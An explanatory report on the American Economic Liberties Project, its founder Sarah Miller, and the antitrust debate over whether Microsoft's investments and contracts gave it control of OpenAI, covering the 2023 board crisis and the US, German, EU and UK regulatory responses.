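# Sarah Miller, Economic Liberties and the argument that Microsoft controls OpenAI

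## Who are Sarah Miller and Economic Liberties, and what did Microsoft's deal with OpenAI contain?

In February 2020 Sarah Miller founded the American Economic Liberties Project (Economic Liberties), an advocacy group in Washington that campaigns for stricter use of antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Among other deals, the group has criticised Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. From 2019 Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI without buying it, and signed contracts that made Microsoft OpenAI's cloud supplier and gave it a licence to OpenAI's technology. Economic Liberties calls such an arrangement a "quasi-merger", meaning a deal that gives a large firm influence over an AI company without a formal purchase. The label matters because an authority can stop a merger before it happens, but usually has to challenge an ordinary commercial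 contract afterwards and show that the contract does harm.

### Miller's career and the group's outlook

Before turning to antitrust, Miller worked in economic policy at the US Treasury from 2010 to 2012. The department's failure to help homeowners while it shored up big banks left her "dissatisfied", she told the New York Times for a 2020 profile, which The Irish Times republished as *Washington lobbyist leading the push to break up corporate monopolies*. In 2017 she joined the Open Markets Institute, a research and advocacy group led by the former reporter Barry Lynn, and became its deputy director. There she helped lead Freedom From Facebook, a coalition of liberal groups that wanted federal officials to break up the company. The coalition used public pressure, for example by buying an advertisement in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's campus newspaper when Facebook's chief operating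 officer, Sheryl Sandberg, gave the 2018 commencement speech there.

Economic Liberties grew out of that work. Miller left Open Markets at the beginning of 2020 to run the new group, which planned to spend $3 million in its first year. The money came from philanthropic organisations, including the Omidyar Network, which has links to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The early team included Matt Stoller, a longtime Open Markets fellow who writes about monopoly and later became Economic Liberties' director of research.

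The group holds that a few companies dominate far too many American markets, and that lax enforcement let this happen. US antitrust policy has long focused mainly on whether a merger or business practice hurts consumers, often by looking at prices. Economic Liberties wants to abandon that test. *The Courage to Learn*, its January 2021 programme for Congress and the incoming Biden administration, proposes a "structuralist" approach, which treats the structure of a market (how many firms compete in it, and how large they are) as a concern in its own right. In a July 2020 essay, Miller blamed monopolies for part of the inequality in wealth and presented concentrated economic power as a danger to democracy, according to the summary of her publications in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Sarah Miller*. The complaint extends beyond technology. In the 2020 profile, Miller listed meat processing,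 baby formula, pacemakers and plagiarism-detection software as markets that a few firms had "rolled up".

Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told the same newspaper that the claim that weak enforcement had caused a general decline in competition was "overstated", and that breaking up existing companies was hardly feasible legally. That dispute is about the whole economy and doesn't settle anything about OpenAI, but it helps explain why the group took an interest in the deal. A group concerned with who holds power in a market would not be much reassured by the absence of a purchase contract.

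Miller left the group in March 2023. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Executive Director to Depart for Role at FTC* (2023) announced that she would advise Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. She later became Khan's chief of staff. She returned to Economic Liberties in February 2025 to join its board of directors, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Welcomes Founder Sarah Miller as a Member* (2025). By then, Nidhi Hegde was the group's executive director. Miller is also senior adviser at the Center for Law and the Economy, which Columbia Law School launched in April 2026 under Khan and the banking scholar Lev Menand.

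Who can be credited with the argument about OpenAI depends on these dates. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. In January 2024, the FTC opened a study of the deal. Miller was working for the FTC, not Economic Liberties, during both events. Stoller spoke for Economic Liberties when the study began, in the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024).

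As director, Miller criticised Microsoft over a different deal, its purchase of the video-game publisher Activision Blizzard for nearly $69 billion, which the FTC sued to block in December 2022. Miller called the purchase "unlawful" in the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC’s Suit to Block Microsoft-Activision is the Only Appropriate Response* (2022), and argued that the authorities should block it rather than settle for promises of good behaviour, since earlier settlements had failed. After Microsoft filed its defence, she criticised the company's president, Brad Smith. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith is No Different Than Any Other Monopolist* accuses him of posing as a reasonable, progressive businessman. Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI a few weeks later, on 23 January 2023, while Miller still ran the group. The American Economic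 Liberties Project's *Jim Jordan Is a Big Tech Ally* (2023) and its other press releases from 17 to 27 January dealt with Congress, Ticketmaster, Google's advertising business, a hospital chain and a grocery merger. No public statement by Miller about Microsoft and OpenAI has come to light, from those years or from the time since she left the FTC. The silence in January 2023 is not very surprising, because ChatGPT was two months old and nobody had announced an acquisition.

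### Mergers, minority stakes and control

In a merger review, an authority examines an acquisition for harm to competition, often before the deal closes. In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department share this work and antitrust enforcement in general. They divide the cases. For example, the FTC handled the Microsoft and Activision case, and the Justice Department sued Google over digital advertising in January 2023. They also work together on guidance. In February 2026, they jointly asked the public whether they should issue new guidance on collaborations among competitors, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center.

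Microsoft wanted to buy all of Activision, so nobody doubted that it would gain control, and the dispute was about the consequences. With OpenAI, the dispute begins with whether Microsoft has control at all. Microsoft held less than half of the company, and a minority holder cannot normally outvote the other owners. It may still have considerable power through a veto over certain decisions, a seat on the board, or its position as the one supplier the company cannot do without.

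British law distinguishes three degrees of such power, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, sets out in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The lowest is material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy without being able to decide it. An investor has this if the managers must listen to it and often accommodate it. The next is de facto control, the power to decide policy in practice without a majority of the votes. The highest is full legal control. The CMA concedes that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so an authority has to look at how the relationship works from day to day as well as at the contracts.

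### The deal from 2019 to autumn 2023

The partnership began on 22 July 2019 with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Microsoft (2019) announced that the two companies would build supercomputers together on Azure, its cloud-computing service, and that OpenAI would move its own services there. OpenAI (2019) said it made the deal because of the cost of computing power. It said that building a product could have covered the cost but would have changed its focus, so it preferred to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the "preferred partner" for bringing it to market. OpenAI also faced competitive pressure. Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that rival laboratories inside large cloud companies did not have to pay market rates for server time.

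Microsoft invested again in March 2021, in an amount that the CMA withheld from its published decision for commercial reasons, and then put in $10 billion in January 2023. At the time, Microsoft spoke only of a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" and, PYMNTS reported, declined to comment on the terms, so the $13 billion total that circulated in autumn 2023 was a press figure. Microsoft later confirmed it in a financial filing, which the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes. The filing describes the $13 billion as "total funding commitments", so some of the money may not have reached OpenAI by autumn 2023.

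Not all of the investment was cash. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a November 2023 podcast that it came partly "in the form of compute" (quoted in O'Brien, 2024, *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*), meaning time on Microsoft's machines, in effect cloud credits. Kahn noted in 2019 that part of the first billion might also return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. FTC staff later found that AI partnerships of this type obliged the developer to spend much of the investment with the investor, which they call "circular spending". If Microsoft invests $100 and OpenAI spends $80 of it on Azure, Microsoft gains $80 of revenue, and its real outlay is the other $20 plus the cost of running the machines. The arrangement limits what the investor can lose, as the FTC staff observe, and leaves the developer with less money to spend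 elsewhere.

OpenAI could not have taken much of its business elsewhere in any case, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider for research, for its products and for the interface through which other businesses use its models. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and buy dedicated supercomputer capacity from Microsoft. Large AI models need great numbers of specialised chips, wired together to work in parallel, and only a few companies can supply these at the scale OpenAI wanted. Of all the terms in the contracts, this exclusivity gave Microsoft the most obvious means of pressure, because a delay in delivery could slow both OpenAI's research and its sales. However, the contracts also obliged Microsoft to build and deliver the machines it had promised.

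The licence changed more over the years. In 2019 OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, told Kahn that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. By 2023 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with certain exceptions, though OpenAI kept identical rights. The most important exception was artificial general intelligence (AGI), to which OpenAI alone held the rights. OpenAI described AGI in 2019 as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each at the level of a world expert. But OpenAI also gained some commercial freedom. The 2019 agreements had made Microsoft solely responsible for selling what came out of the partnership. The 2021 agreements allowed OpenAI to sell too, and by 2023 each company was sharing revenue from the technology with the other. Both could therefore offer products built on the same models, and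 they competed for some of the same customers. Nadella compared the relationship to Microsoft's long partnership with the chipmaker Intel.

OpenAI was a "capped-profit" company, so Microsoft's share of its profits was limited. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit at the top of the structure. For the first backers the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Microsoft was not in that first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap.

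Accounts differ on whether this made Microsoft a part-owner. Brockman said in 2019 that Microsoft "owns a significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit company. In December 2023, as regulators were taking an interest, a Microsoft spokesperson said that it "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and had only a right to a share of profit distributions, Fortune (2023) reported. Part of the contradiction arises because "OpenAI" can mean either the nonprofit or the for-profit company. Microsoft had no interest in the nonprofit, but it was the largest investor in the for-profit company, with a claim on profits and votes on a narrow range of matters. Describing this as not owning "any portion" is legalistic, but the claim did not carry the powers of an ordinary shareholder.

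Those powers belonged to the nonprofit. Under the 2023 agreement, a management company wholly owned by the nonprofit set OpenAI's strategy and ran its daily business, and OpenAI chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft's voting rights were limited to the kind that typically protect a financial investor, although the CMA redacted one further right from the published text. Senior people at the two companies were in regular contact. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that has opposed Economic Liberties on other subjects, denied that Microsoft had any "direct corporate control" in its *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership* (2023), which was a fair point about the formal position. The argument for de facto control therefore has to rest on the money, the computing power and the licence.

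Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never used that right, and the January 2023 agreements did not include it. At the start of November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, and the other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not. The board could dismiss the company's chief executive without first telling Microsoft, even though Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in the company.

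## What did Economic Liberties argue, and what did the November 2023 board crisis add?

Economic Liberties was late to address Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. In the group's November newsletter, *Morgan’s Monopoly Digest*, Harper (2023) warned that large technology firms had advantages in AI that newcomers would struggle to overcome, but did not mention the deal. The crisis on OpenAI's board followed, and critics of the deal seized on it. By the end of January 2024, Economic Liberties had signed two letters that named Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and issued its own statement.

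On 17 November 2023, the day of the dismissal, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Lina Khan at the FTC and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, about large technology companies' investments in AI. It is unclear whether Economic Liberties signed, so it is safest not to count the letter among its statements. When Economic Liberties and other groups wrote to the same two officials in December, they said only that "many of us" had been behind the November letter. They also wrote that the turmoil at OpenAI came in the days after that letter, so it was not a response to the crisis.

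### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. The board had chosen the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. She called Satya Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. These details come from documents in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them in January 2026 and cautioned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

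By Saturday evening Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary to take in OpenAI's staff, ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. It estimated that hiring them would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the OpenAI equity they had been promised. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, and Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to Lazzaro (2023), in *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs*.

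The board gave way on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a seat on the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed as a director, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined.

Eight days later he announced that Microsoft would have a board observer, who could attend meetings and see confidential information but not vote, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). Microsoft had pushed for the seat and kept it until July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Bass and Nylen's *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder* (2023) reported that Microsoft executives had hesitated because they feared any seat might attract regulators, but they wanted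 to watch their partner more closely and protect the investment.

### The two December letters

Economic Liberties' first known statement on the deal was a letter of 4 December to Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council, which advises the president. The Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, led the effort, and Economic Liberties and nine others also signed. They complained that President Biden's recent executive order on AI did too little about competition. They argued that large companies were extending their dominance by buying AI start-ups and taking "strategic minority stakes", such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's in Anthropic, a rival developer. They called "efforts to control AI companies through minority stakes" dangerous to competition, a phrase that leaves open whether the efforts had succeeded.

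The signatories wanted new policy, not a case against Microsoft, and they did not mention the board crisis. They asked for further guidance on competition in AI, public investment in infrastructure and support for open-source software. They also wanted the administration to explore structural separation, which keeps a company that runs essential infrastructure out of the businesses that depend on it. Microsoft does not seem to have been the main target. When the Tech Oversight Project publicised the letter the next day, it named Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as examples of "gatekeepers" but left out Microsoft.

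Economic Liberties and 22 other organisations, including Demand Progress, Public Citizen, Greenpeace and the Open Markets Institute, addressed the letter of 20 December to Khan and Kanter, who could bring a case. Miller was working for Khan by then. This time the organisations put OpenAI near the top. They wrote that the turmoil there and Microsoft's arrival on the board had shown that "things have gotten even worse".

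Khan and Kanter had cracked down on mergers, and the groups suggested that the largest firms "may be attempting to avoid further antitrust scrutiny" when they buy a big minority share of an AI developer instead of the whole business. To show how often these companies normally buy AI companies, the groups counted 21 acquisitions by Apple since 2017 and 17 by Microsoft since 2010.

The groups' suggestion doesn't fit the start of Microsoft's deal well, because Microsoft first invested in 2019, two years before Khan took over the FTC. Microsoft had a different reason to invest then, according to its internal emails from that summer. Scott had become "very, very worried" about how far the company lagged behind Google in training AI models. Bass and Nylen reported that Microsoft took a share of profits instead of ordinary stock in January 2023 because of OpenAI's capped-profit structure. Still,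 the suggestion is more plausible for 2023 than for 2019. The FTC had sued to stop the Activision purchase only weeks before the January deal, and Microsoft could hardly have expected an easy review if it had tried to buy OpenAI as well.

The rest of the argument concerned Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board. The groups wrote loosely that Microsoft had "joined OpenAI's board of directors", but immediately added that it had no vote. They said the seat indicated "a greater level of access and control" over OpenAI's management and future. To show that someone without a vote can matter, they cited a 2020 statement by two FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in a case about the tobacco company Altria and the e-cigarette maker Juul. The commissioners wrote that observers often take part in confidential discussions of strategy, can argue for the outcome they prefer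 and may see key data: "While they don't have a vote, they certainly have a say." The groups also predicted that Microsoft would be able to leak information selectively and interfere with decisions out of public view. They offered no evidence that it had done so, but Altman had announced the seat only three weeks earlier.

The groups also needed a law that the observer seat might violate. The Clayton Act, a US antitrust statute of 1914, restricts the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, since that person could carry plans from one to the other. An observer is neither, but in November 2022 the FTC had issued a policy on "unfair methods of competition", which a separate statute prohibits. Under this policy, conduct can be unfair if it violates the spirit of the antitrust laws. One example the FTC gave was shared directors and officers whom the Clayton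 Act's literal wording does not cover. To extend the policy to observers, the groups cited lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini, who had read it broadly enough to include them.

OpenAI's nonprofit status was another difficulty, because the FTC does not ordinarily have jurisdiction over nonprofit corporations. The groups replied in a footnote that the agency can act when a nonprofit operates for its members' profit. They thought this described OpenAI exactly, because its nonprofit ran a subsidiary valued at $86 billion and benefited investors such as Microsoft.

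This legal theory requires two competitors and a channel for confidential information between them, whether or not Microsoft controls OpenAI. The companies sold to some of the same customers, and the observer could read the board's papers. Jennifer Rie, an antitrust analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, similarly told Bass and Nylen that the observer would learn more about OpenAI's plans even with no right to influence them. But a rule against shared directors assumes that the two companies are otherwise independent, so it does little to help show that one had already taken over the other.

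The groups could only infer control from Microsoft's access to OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bass and Nylen that the observer had no "governing authority or control" over the company's operations. Weinstein (2023), a law professor at Cardozo, pointed out in *How OpenAI Is Boosting Scrutiny of Microsoft’s Market Power* that Microsoft's representative was now "in the room", and that people outside it could not know whether this amounted to control.

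The groups' request was accordingly cautious. They urged the two agencies to investigate concentration in AI and take "appropriate action" under the antitrust laws. They did not ask the agencies to unwind Microsoft's investment, and they did not call it a merger themselves. They used the phrase "de facto merger" once, to describe what Britain's CMA had said it would examine.

### Did the crisis reveal control?

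The groups themselves noted that Microsoft's leaders had reportedly learned of the dismissal at almost the same time as the public, which counts against control before the crisis. Choosing the chief executive is among a board's most important jobs, and an investor with de facto control would expect to make that decision, or at least to hear about it in advance. Nadella was still annoyed in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that a director should have contacted him as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

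Microsoft did have other kinds of power. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Because Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money that counted towards the vote, it could effectively veto these decisions, though evidently not the firing of a chief executive. Its funding also gave it influence. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing, and OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response. It is not unusual for an investor to set conditions for the next round of funding, but OpenAI had few other places to find $10 billion.

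The reversal of Altman's dismissal is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had promised them jobs, along with the computers and the licence to carry on the same work. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella said in an interview during the crisis, adding that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", as The American Bazaar recounted. In court he said that he had been reassuring customers that Microsoft's products would keep working. That is believable, but he could reassure them because Microsoft's rights to the technology would have survived OpenAI's collapse.

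Even so, Microsoft did not reverse the decision alone. Other investors also pressed the board, and many employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign before Microsoft publicly offered them jobs. Microsoft also risked losing customers. More than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend, according to a report in The Information that Lazzaro cited, and some considered leaving Azure. Nadella testified that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", only better than losing them to a competitor. Microsoft would not have needed a $25 billion fallback plan if it had fully controlled OpenAI.

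The text messages about the new board are more awkward for Microsoft. On 21 November, while Altman was negotiating his return, he discussed candidates with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott's reply about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was "Strong strong no". According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Neither got a seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

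GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto", but Summers joined the board even though Smith thought him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. But Altman also asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" the three directors he proposed, which a chief executive would be unlikely to ask an ordinary supplier. The messages show that Microsoft influenced the choice of OpenAI's directors when Altman badly needed its support, but not that it could have imposed a board against his wishes.

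None of this was public when Economic Liberties signed the December letters, and no court has decided what it proves. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach of OpenAI's charitable purpose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the finding and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

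### Stoller's "quasi-mergers" and the stronger claims of others

On 25 January 2024, the FTC opened a 6(b) study, which compels companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law, and sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The American Economic Liberties Project issued a statement in its own name the same day. In it, Matt Stoller welcomed the study and described the partnerships between large technology firms and AI companies as "big quasi-mergers". He said the large firms "know they can't buy the top AI companies", so they were "exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition".

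In December the coalition had written that companies "may be" avoiding scrutiny. Stoller stated this as a fact about what the companies knew, but his three-sentence comment gave no evidence for it and did not discuss Microsoft's contracts or the board crisis. He was more guarded than the coalition about the degree of Microsoft's power, describing it as influence rather than control. He asked only that enforcers "step in", and added that they were already doing so.

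Other critics went further than Economic Liberties. While the staff still seemed likely to move, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called Microsoft's investments "a de facto acquisition" in *For Microsoft, the OpenAI tumult is ‘heads I win, tails you lose’*, published in The Hill. ARTICLE 19 came closer to Stoller's position when it complained, in its *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, about commercial arrangements "seemingly designed to avoid the appearance of control".

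Brian Callaci's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga*, in The Nation, developed the argument furthest, in more detail than any of Economic Liberties' statements. Callaci thought the offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff looked like a de facto acquisition, but one that Microsoft probably never meant to complete. He argued that Microsoft didn't need to, because exclusive licences and command of OpenAI's computing power already gave it control without an owner's legal responsibilities. He therefore wanted new limits on contracts that let one company run another, as well as changes to merger policy. But on 17 November the board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft, which it could not have done if Microsoft had really been in charge.

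Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, drew nearly the opposite lesson about antitrust. Hiring OpenAI's staff would arguably have been "a merger of sorts" and would have alarmed the authorities. Meyer thought Altman's return avoided that problem because Microsoft went back to being a minority investor, with more influence over OpenAI's decisions than before.

### Nadella's defence of partnerships

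Microsoft replied that such deals increase competition. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Nadella argued that partnerships were one way to compete with "vertically integrated" companies, which own several stages of the business, as Google does with its AI laboratory, cloud service and consumer products. Mathews (2024), in *The FTC’s inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet’s AI alliances*, reported the remark and a statement by Rima Alaily, a Microsoft vice president, that partnerships between "independent companies" were promoting competition and speeding up innovation.

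OpenAI's history gives this some support. ITIF said Microsoft's money, along with its technical and legal help, made OpenAI's products possible. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, agreed that OpenAI needed a rich backer. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he testified in 2026.

But the need for computers does not by itself justify exclusivity. OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud in 2016, moved to Microsoft's, and then used Google's for a project on the video game Dota 2 after Microsoft found the cost too high. Suppliers had competed for its business until the 2019 deal ended that competition. The partnership might also have reduced competition from Microsoft itself. Bill Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of betting on OpenAI, and Rie saw a potential problem if the partnership led the company to cut back its own research. ICCL (2024), an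 Irish civil liberties group, feared the loss of a company that might eventually have threatened Microsoft, Google and Amazon if it had stayed independent.

Nadella's defence also depends on OpenAI making its own decisions, which is the point in dispute. If Microsoft made them, the partnership would not add a competitor, and the two together would be one more vertically integrated company of the kind that Nadella said partnerships could challenge.

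## Did the deal escape merger review, and what did the authorities decide?

A person familiar with the matter told Bass and Nylen that Microsoft did not notify the US antitrust agencies before it put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023. Whether it should have depends on how OpenAI's investors would divide its profits and assets, not on who supplied its computers. Authorities in Germany, the European Union and Britain looked at Microsoft's influence more broadly, but none opened an in-depth merger investigation.

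### The American reporting rules

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquiring "the whole or any part" of another company's stock or assets where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, so buying even a minority stake can break the law. A separate provision, added in 1976, requires companies to report certain large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before completing them. The agencies can also use Section 7 to challenge deals that companies didn't have to report, but by then the companies have usually completed them. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 unreported deals in about a decade, according to a 2021 study that FTC staff cite, and 94 of those exceeded the size at which the law normally requires a report.

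OpenAI's profit-making arm was a limited liability company, and an investor in one of those has to report only on gaining control. In an ordinary corporation, a purchase of $10 billion of voting shares would normally have required a report, whatever percentage it represented. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) defines control of such a company as a right to at least 50% of its profits, or of its assets if it dissolves. In an email released by the FTC (2018), an official confirmed that this was still the test in 2018.

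Bass and Nylen's source said that Microsoft had not reported the deal because it did not amount to control. They also wrote that US law never requires a report when the target is not a corporation. That has been wrong since a rule change in April 2005. Before then it was nearly true, because an investor could take 99% of such a company without filing.

The rule counts rights to profits, and the test is how large the share is. Microsoft's public defence, that it owned no part of OpenAI and was "simply entitled to a share of profit distributions", therefore doesn't settle the matter either. The FTC refused requests to exempt investors who had no vote, or who held economic rights without any power to govern.

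Microsoft was to receive almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment, up to a cap, one person told Bass and Nylen. FTC staff give the reported cap as $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed. If "almost half" means 49%, Microsoft was just under the line. However, its share would fall to nothing once it reached the cap, and the FTC has special instructions for shares that change:

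| Right to profits | Right to assets on dissolution | What decides control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Half or more of either |
| Variable | Fixed | Half or more of the assets |
| Fixed | Variable | Half or more of the profits |
| Variable | Variable | Half or more of the assets, as if the company dissolved on the day of the deal |

If both of Microsoft's rights were variable, its profit share would not count. The companies would instead apply their agreement's formula for dividing the assets to OpenAI's latest balance sheet, as FTC staff advised in 2006. For example, using invented figures, OpenAI might have $4 billion left after paying its debts. If the formula gave Microsoft $2.2 billion, or 55%, it would have to report the deal, even with only 49% of the profits. If it gave Microsoft $1.8 billion, or 45%, it would not have to report. The same test would apply to an investor that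 took 75% of profits until it had recovered its money and 49% afterwards. The FTC admitted that the method was "not a perfect solution" and might produce anomalies.

The FTC exempts even an investor above 50% from merger review if the investor puts in only cash, does so to provide financing, and gives up control once it has earned its return. The FTC regards such a deal as similar to a secured loan. Microsoft would have had trouble using this exemption, since Nadella said that part of the investment came as computing time.

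For merger reporting purposes, an investor acquires a nonprofit when it gains the right to name at least half of the directors. Microsoft never had the right to name more than one director of the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI.

Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can complete the calculation, because the law keeps merger filings confidential and the companies have not published the formula for dividing OpenAI's assets. In January 2025, after a year of study, FTC staff still knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership.

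Critics such as Steven Weber, who called the investments a de facto acquisition, were in effect accusing Microsoft of acquiring OpenAI without reporting it. To prove that it broke the reporting rules, they would have to show that it crossed the 50% line, not just that it had influence over OpenAI. When the FTC drafted the 2005 rule, Bank of America and a section of the Virginia State Bar asked it to define control by who governs a company instead of by who profits. The FTC refused because limited liability companies have "an endless range of different governance structures". As a result, an investor with half the profits and no vote must file, while one with 49% of the profits and exclusive control of the company's computing supply need not. This gap somewhat supports Stoller's complaint that large firms can gain influence without calling it an acquisition, though it doesn't show that Microsoft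 chose the structure for that purpose.

### Germany and the European Union

Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, applied a much broader test. It reached its decision on 23 September 2023, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), and announced it two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the crisis played no part in the decision.

German merger law covers deals that give one company "material competitive influence" over another, even without control. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* concludes that Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI by 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. But the companies had to notify the deal only if OpenAI also did substantial business in Germany, which it did not do until 2023. A later strengthening of the link could have created a new duty to notify.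 The office examined the latest contracts, including the January 2023 investment, and found that the link had not deepened, so the deal was not subject to merger control.

Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, said the office would look again if Microsoft's influence grew. The office also pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI's cooperation still had to comply with ordinary competition law, because the law did not treat them as affiliated companies.

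The European Commission has a stricter test than Germany's. A spokesperson told Bass and Nylen that the Commission can review a deal only if control changes on a lasting basis. In January 2024 it announced that it was checking whether Microsoft's investment met that condition. Three months later, *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported that the Commission had decided against a formal investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, so the Commission's reasoning is much less clear than the German or British authority's.

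### The British decision

The CMA took the longest and gave the fullest explanation. It invited comments on 8 December 2023, formally opened its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to the timeline in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

Microsoft conceded during the inquiry that it had held material influence, the lowest of the three levels of control in UK law, since 2019. That alone would once have allowed the CMA to review the deal. But in 2019 its staff saw no reason to investigate, since AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, and the authority again declined because it thought Microsoft's influence had not changed since 2019. By the time of the board crisis, it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, so the CMA could act only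 if Microsoft had moved up a level, from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to deciding it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had told the CMA that Microsoft lacked "direct corporate control". On this view there was no merger, because the nonprofit managed OpenAI and Microsoft could not appoint its directors. Microsoft made the same argument and cited OpenAI's behavior. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's storage service. It had also made a deal with Apple. Although a subsidiary can compete with its parent, a parent that decided the subsidiary's commercial policy would be unlikely to let it go this far.

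OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The published decision omits what the inputs were. OpenAI had earlier had a reason to play down Microsoft's power, but by September 2024 it was seeking changes to its contracts and so had a reason to stress that power.

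The internal documents showed that Microsoft had more influence than its formal rights suggested. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, and that its control over computing power let it apply significant pressure. This had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI's deal with Apple did go ahead, but Microsoft seems to have been content with it, so it is weaker evidence of independence than Microsoft suggested.

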